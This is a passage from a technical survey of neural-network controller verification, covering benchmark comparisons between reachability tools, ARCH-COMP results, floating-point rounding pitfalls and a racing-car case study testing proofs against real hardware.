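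How time is measured can matter just as much. JuliaReach normally reports the time of a second run, after a warm-up run. Wang and colleagues timed the first run instead, to treat all tools alike, and found that memory allocation took up most of it. As a result, JuliaReach took between 16 and 21 seconds on almost every small benchmark, regardless of difficulty. First-run time is a fair measure for someone who wants to verify a single controller once, but it greatly overstates the time needed per box when someone verifies thousands of starting boxes in one session.

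Some goal sets also changed between the two papers.

| Case | Goal in 2021 | Goal in 2023 | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4, sigmoid and tanh | x₁ in [−0.05, 0.05], x₂ in [−0.05, 0] | x₁ in [−0.2, −0.1], x₂ in [0, 0.05] | Reached in 2021, not reached in 2023 |
| B5, sigmoid | x₁ in [−0.4, −0.28], x₂ in [0.05, 0.22] | x₁ in [−0.43, −0.15], x₂ in [0.05, 0.22] | Not reached in either |
| B5, tanh | x₁ in [−0.43, −0.38], x₂ in [0.16, 0.18] | x₁ in [−0.43, −0.15], x₂ in [0.05, 0.22] | Reached in both |
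| Mountain Car, small network | Position at least 0.45 | Position at least 0.2, velocity at least 0 | Reached in both |

The opposite verdicts for B4 are consistent because the two goal regions do not overlap, so a trajectory can pass through one and miss the other.

For B5 with the tanh controller, the 2023 paper's goal region contains the 2021 paper's and has nearly 50 times its area, which made the task much easier. RINO, which combines intervals with Taylor series in time, proved the property for the larger goal in 2.7 seconds, whereas the earlier Verisig and ReachNN* had both returned Unknown for the smaller one. The two papers' results therefore cannot be used to compare the tools' precision on this benchmark.

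### The ARCH-COMP competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition held with a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. One category covers closed-loop systems with neural network controllers. The organizers do not rank the tools. Developers submit their own tools and choose the settings, so the results don't suffer from testers being unfamiliar with the software. All the tools run on the same server, which has a 64-core AMD processor.

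The 2025 and 2026 editions used the same 12 benchmarks. Besides TORA, cruise control, attitude control, docking and the large quadrotor, they include pendulums, an airplane, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a cart that balances a pole. Several benchmarks come in more than one version, for a total of 23 instances. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part in both years, and NNV only in 2025.

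In the 2026 results that Sasaki and colleagues report, CORA and CROWN-Reach each settled 21 of the 23 instances, and JuliaReach settled 15. CORA settled one of its instances from a smaller starting set than the benchmark specifies. Seven of CORA's answers and seven of CROWN-Reach's were disproofs, which are usually quick to find. The table gives the times in seconds for the properties that at least one of the three tools proved, except for the aircraft system. A dash means the tool's results do not list the benchmark.

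| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.49 |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| TORA, tanh | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.12 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.65 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown |
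| Robot navigation, standard controller | 412 | 135 | Not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Cart and pole | 227, smaller start | Unknown | – |

No tool was best on every benchmark. Polynomial zonotopes gave CORA a large lead on the quadrotor, but it could not prove the double pendulum property. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that property by splitting the starting set. JuliaReach was the fastest on cruise control and on two of the TORA controllers, but it returned Unknown on the quadrotor and could prove the property there only from a starting box 100 times narrower in each of six coordinates.

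The tool immrax settled six instances, most of them in under a second. Its times are not comparable with those of the other tools because it assumes that the controller acts continuously. Under that assumption, the single pendulum violates its specification, whereas the other three tools prove the property for the original loop. For attitude control, the results table marks the property as disproved by immrax, but the accompanying text describes a successful verification.

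Docking remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety condition, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, but the size of the starting set seems at least as important. In 2023, POLAR-Express proved the same speed limit for a spacecraft that started at a fixed velocity from anywhere in a square 2 units wide. In the competition, the square is 36 units wide, the velocity is uncertain, and the network has four times as many neurons per layer. JuliaReach can also prove the competition's property if the range of starting velocities is halved.

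### Progress from year to year

The verdicts in 2026 were almost the same as those in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). The main change was in the speed of JuliaReach, whose developers had rewritten its Taylor-model libraries. Its time fell from 40 minutes to 14 for the less robust double pendulum, and from 232 seconds to 66 for TORA with the ReLU controller.

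TORA also shows how much the settings matter. In 2021, JuliaReach took 34 minutes for this controller on a laptop, using polynomials of order 8 in time and order 3 in the starting state (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021, *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*). In 2025 and 2026 it split the starting set into the same 240 boxes, but used only order 3 in time and 1 in the starting state, with a much looser error tolerance. The faster machine must account for part of the gain, but the developers also found that they did not need such high orders. In 2026, JuliaReach used order 1 in the starting state for every benchmark whose settings the report lists.

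Although the main attraction of Taylor models is that they can represent curved sets, a linear dependence on the starting state is often sufficient if the starting boxes are small enough, and the polynomials stay short. Higher orders can still be useful. JuliaReach split the less robust double pendulum into 72 boxes and still needed 14 minutes, and it failed on the quadrotor, where the starting set is large and splitting 12 state variables takes a lot of computation.

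A twofold difference in time between two tools that both finish in a few seconds could be due to chance or to a minor change in the software. On the same server, CORA took 2.7 seconds to disprove the airplane's property in 2025 and 6.8 seconds in 2026, and most of immrax's times roughly doubled.

The specifications have also changed over the years, so the changed verdicts on the single pendulum and the less robust double pendulum are not evidence that the tools have improved. In 2021, all tools that analyzed the single pendulum disproved its property. Three tools proved it in 2026, but by then the upper limit of the starting angle had dropped from 1.2 to 1.175. For the less robust double pendulum, the safe range grew from [−1, 1.7] to [−1.7, 2] in each coordinate.

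TORA with the sigmoid controller is the closest thing to a common yardstick for the whole period, because its starting box and goal have stayed the same since the Verisig 2.0 paper. Assuming that the network is also unchanged, the times are:

- Verisig 2.0 on 40 cores in 2021: 50 seconds
- POLAR-Express on 12 threads in 2023: 0.52 seconds
- CROWN-Reach in 2026: 7.1 seconds
- CORA in 2026: 4.7 seconds
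- JuliaReach in 2026: 0.15 seconds

The machines differ, and JuliaReach's time probably excludes the warm-up run that made up most of its 19.5 seconds in the 2023 test. Even so, Verisig 2.0's times on this benchmark are clearly out of date, because several methods now take a few seconds or less to do a task that once took most of a minute on a large server.

### Which tools took part

Verisig entered the competition in 2019 and 2021, and by 2021 it already had preconditioning, shrink wrapping and parallel code. According to Johnson and colleagues, it applied to only two of that year's seven benchmarks because it supports only smooth activation functions. It verified both, but for cruise control it used a different controller from the other tools and a starting range of 1 metre for the lead car's position instead of the benchmark's 20. The report gives no times for Verisig.

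POLAR took part in 2022 alongside CORA, JuliaReach and NNV (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*). The developers still ran their tools on their own machines that year. Neither Verisig nor POLAR appears among the tools for 2024, 2025 or 2026, and the 2023 report has no author from either team.

Entering the competition is voluntary and takes time, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, and research groups move on to other projects, so the absence of Verisig and POLAR-Express is not evidence that they would have done badly. Verisig's developers were evidently still working on it, since they extended it in 2026 to controllers that run gradient descent. Verisig does not support ReLU, but this explains only part of its absence, because the TORA, attitude control, docking and quadrotor benchmarks all have controllers with smooth activation functions. POLAR-Express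 supports ReLU, so this restriction does not explain its absence.

POLAR-Express's lead over CORA and JuliaReach dates from 2023 and may no longer hold. JuliaReach has become several times faster on some benchmarks since 2025. On the large quadrotor, POLAR-Express took 529 seconds in 2023 and CORA took 33 seconds in 2026, but CORA ran on a more powerful machine and its developers had tuned it for the task. Only running both tools again on the same server would show which is now faster.

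None of the four tools listed as participants in the 2026 competition carries Taylor models through the neural network, although two use them for the plant. The competition's results therefore do not test preconditioning or shrink wrapping inside the network.

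## What does a verified result prove?

A verified result is a theorem about a mathematical model of the closed loop. If X₀ is the set of starting states, T the length of the run and ψ the safety property, the theorem states:

For every starting state in X₀ and every time t from 0 to T, the model's state at time t satisfies ψ.

For a goal region, a verified result proves that every trajectory from X₀ is in the region at some time up to T. Wang and colleagues prove a more detailed, non-probabilistic version for POLAR-Express. If (p, I) is the Taylor model for one time step, then for each starting state c, the box p(c, τ) + I contains the state that the modeled system reaches from c at time τ within that step.

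The theorem covers only starts within X₀ and times up to T. The Verisig 2.0 paper defines the problem for all t ≥ 0, but the racing car's run lasts only seven seconds. To cover unlimited time, one could prove that the car always leaves a turn in a state within the set it started from when it entered the hallway before that turn. The same proof would then apply to every later turn of a square track. The existing proof does not do this, and the car is still accelerating when its run begins.

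### Rounding inside the tool

A verification tool computes with floating-point numbers, so rounding errors can make a set slightly too small unless the tool rounds every bound outward. In 64-bit arithmetic, each operation can change a result by about one part in 10¹⁶. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), PyRAT, a tool for verifying neural networks, supports outward rounding only on CPUs and lets users switch it off to save time.

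Preconditioning assumes that QQᵀ is exactly the identity matrix, but with a computed Q the product is off by perhaps 10⁻¹⁵. Ivanov and colleagues note in the Verisig 2.0 paper that the remainder may need to be enlarged to include this error, so it is unclear whether the tool does this. A simple way to make the step rigorous is to treat the computed Q as exact and replace Qᵀ with an interval enclosure of Q⁻¹, since the method works with any invertible matrix.

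The elaborate form of shrink wrapping inverts the matrix M of linear coefficients. According to the same paper, this can leave a small remainder. The remainder's size depends on M. For the nearly parallel axes (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), inversion can magnify a relative error about 2,000 times, from 10⁻¹⁶ to 2 · 10⁻¹³. Verisig 2.0's box rule avoids the inversion.

These errors are much smaller than the 10⁻⁶ at which shrink wrapping becomes an option in Verisig 2.0. But they grow as they pass around the loop, like any other error, and a tool can only bound that growth if it includes them in the remainder.

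Optimization solvers can make larger numerical mistakes. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) report on a network that other researchers had designed to trigger such mistakes. The network fooled three of the eight verifier set-ups that could be tested on it, and all three use optimization. Dutta and colleagues' regression method also relies on a mixed-integer solver, so its error bounds could be wrong for a similar reason.

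### Rounding in the controller

The tool treats the network as a function on the real numbers, but the machine runs it in floating point. Even a tool with perfect arithmetic would therefore analyze a different function from the one the machine computes. In floating point, the result of a sum depends on the precision and the order of the additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

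Szász and colleagues built this sum into a neuron and connected it to a classifier of handwritten digits, so that the neuron's output could trigger wrong answers. The network was 98.11 percent accurate at one precision and 0.11 percent accurate at the other. The accuracy of another of their networks depended on the order of addition. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, it was 0.11 percent accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 percent accurate in batches of ten. All ten verifier set-ups missed both the precision trap and the hardest ordering trap, although none of the eight environments tested set off the latter.

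These networks are sabotaged, with weights as large as 16,777,216, and a trained controller normally has nothing like that. Standard error analysis bounds the rounding error of a sum of n products by roughly n · u · S, where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is 6 · 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit and 1.1 · 10⁻¹⁶ for 64-bit numbers. This holds for any order of addition. For a neuron with 64 inputs between −1 and 1 and weights of ±0.2, S is at most 12.8, so the bound is

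- about 5 · 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic,
- about 9 · 10⁻¹⁴ in 64-bit arithmetic.

A Taylor-model tool could add this bound, along with the error of the computer's tanh function, to every neuron's remainder. In 32-bit arithmetic, this might noticeably widen the computed output range. Each further layer of this kind can widen an interval error 12.8 times, so an error of 5 · 10⁻⁵ could become 0.008 after two more layers, although the true error would be much smaller. In 64-bit arithmetic, the widening would be negligible. For the sabotaged neuron, the bound would be about ±6, so the tool would return Unknown instead of a false proof.

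Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order of addition that gives the largest or smallest result is NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. A safe bound can still cover the worst order without identifying it. They also prove that ordinary interval arithmetic is sound for a deployed network if it uses exactly the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the machine running the network.

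Other researchers verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) states that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs. It also states that ONNX, a common file format for networks, records too little detail about the implementation, so researchers usually write the network in C for such studies.

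Small embedded computers often use fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits after the point. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* notes that current reachability analysis does not account for this, although some methods can generate fixed-point networks with a guaranteed error bound. If a reachability proof allows for any error within that bound at the network's output, the two results together cover the deployed controller.

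*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) models the whole control loop as a game in which one player chooses the control actions and the other disturbs the sensors, the actuators and the computation. A proof that the first player can always keep the system safe holds over unlimited time and despite finite precision.

### Errors in the software

A theorem about an algorithm does not rule out mistakes in the program that implements it. In the POLAR-Express tests, Wang and colleagues found that CORA's reachable sets for the quadrotor with 12 state variables did not contain the simulated trajectories, so they were not over-approximations. On B5, both CORA's reachable sets and its simulations differed from those of the other tools.

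The two cases may have different causes. A simulation does not use the reachable set, so the disagreement on B5 suggests that CORA analyzed a slightly different closed loop, perhaps because of an error in entering the plant or the network. Wang and colleagues do not identify a cause for either problem. CORA still gave the same verdict as POLAR-Express for three of the four B5 controllers, so comparing verdicts on those three would not have revealed the problem.

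CORA's developers have since fixed a bug in how it handles activation functions on large domains, but it is unclear whether the bug affected the tests. CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on a similar quadrotor in the 2026 competition, which is some reassurance about the newer version.

A single simulated trajectory outside the computed set shows that the set is wrong, provided it lies outside by more than the simulator's own error. Trajectories that stay inside prove much less, because the faulty part of the set may lie between the samples, or slack elsewhere in the set may hide a remainder that is too small. Some errors are also too small for simulation to detect, such as the smallest omissions in Bünger's counterexample to the original shrink wrapping theorem.

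Crashes are less dangerous than errors like these. Division by zero stopped RINO three times in the same tests, which left three results missing but produced no false proof.

### The racing car in a real hallway

The model can also differ from the real machine. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested this with the F1/10 racing car, which has to make a right turn between two hallways. They trained 12 controllers that take 21 laser distances as input, tried to verify each one with the original Verisig, and then used all 12 to drive a physical car.

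The model has four state variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. It assumes a constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. It leaves out sideways slip because most verification tools do not support the inverse tangent in the slip formula. It also assumes that each laser ray returns the exact distance to the wall it hits. The real sensor has 1,081 rays, but the largest controller that Verisig could handle used about 40.

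A racing car starts anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide and must stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds. Ivanov and colleagues divided the range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, or 0.2 centimetres for controllers that were harder to verify. The racing car benchmark in the Verisig 2.0 paper uses only one of the 0.5-centimetre pieces, so a proof for that benchmark covers one fortieth of the range.

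Verisig verified seven of the 12 controllers. Each controller then drove the car ten times in a hallway with the modelled dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with the hallway unmodified. The table groups the controllers by training algorithm (TD3 or DDPG) and counts the runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

| Controllers | Verification | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
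|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trained with TD3 | Verified in 0.5 cm pieces | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 2 trained with DDPG | Verified in 0.2 cm pieces | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 trained with DDPG | Not finished | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 1 trained with TD3 | Tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

One verified controller crashed into a wall in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. Its proof was still valid, because it applies only when the model's assumptions hold, and the real sensor broke one of them. When a surface reflects a laser ray away, the sensor receives no return signal, and the wall appears as open space. Covering these surfaces did not remove all the faults.

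With the surfaces covered, verified controllers were safe in 91 percent of runs and unverified ones in 90 percent. This shows that the model was fairly accurate in the covered hallway, but it doesn't show that verification picked out the better controllers. Ivanov and colleagues go further than these data support when they conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the surfaces are covered. In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm mattered far more, with 90 percent of runs safe for TD3 and 37 percent for DDPG.

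A proof can still help to locate the cause of a crash. If a verified controller crashes after starting in the proven range, and the tool is sound, the fault must lie in the sensors, the car model or the way the computer runs the network, whereas an unverified controller might have steered into the wall even with perfect measurements. The proof does not identify which of the three is at fault. Ivanov and colleagues found the reflections by inspecting laser scans. They then simulated the car with five rays near the corner removed, and the controllers with the most real crashes also crashed most often in the simulation.

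The next step is to add the fault to the model and verify again. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used 115 recorded trajectories to train a network that predicts which rays will be reflected, and added a second network that repairs the scan before it reaches the controller. With both networks in the loop, they used Verisig to prove that one of the TD3 controllers turns safely from anywhere in the 20-centimetre range. The proof needed 8,236 pieces, which took about three hours each on average.

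This proof depends on the learned model of the reflections, which predicted all 21 rays correctly in 87 percent of the scans in its training data. In simulations that used the model without the repair network, one controller looked safe in 29 percent of runs, although it had crashed in every real run. Waite and colleagues propose adding a statistical bound on the model's error to the verification and leave a test on the physical car to future work.

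### What Unknown means

An Unknown verdict depends on the tool, its settings and the size of the starting set, and is not evidence that the system is unsafe. For example, POLAR-Express proved the B2 property that Verisig 2.0 had left undecided.

In their 2020 paper, Ivanov and colleagues give a clear example from adaptive cruise control. When they increased the uncertainty in the starting speed, the true reachable sets hardly changed, but the computed ones grew considerably. With a large enough starting set, the tool would fail to prove a property that is true.

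The racing car experiments support the same conclusion. Verisig could not verify one of the small DDPG controllers, even with pieces of 0.1 centimetres, but that controller drove safely in all ten runs with the surfaces covered and in eight of ten with them uncovered. Both verified DDPG controllers did worse. A controller that needs very small pieces should still be tested further, because it may be unusually sensitive to its inputs.

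Proving that a system is unsafe requires a counterexample, which is a starting state from which the model violates the property. Several tools search for one. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the property, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis to make the result rigorous. The set computed from a single starting state is usually very small, so it can lie entirely in the unsafe region and prove the violation. CROWN-Reach also searches by sampling, and JuliaReach picks one starting point and encloses its trajectory.

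Ivanov and colleagues combined search with verification on Mountain Car to try to show that the car climbs the hill with a reward of at least 90 from any starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They found a counterexample at exactly −0.6, then divided the range from −0.59 to −0.4 into 11 pieces and verified each one. The positions between −0.6 and −0.59 remain undecided. The printed list of pieces also skips the positions between −0.415 and −0.41. This is probably a misprint, but the proof as printed does not cover them.
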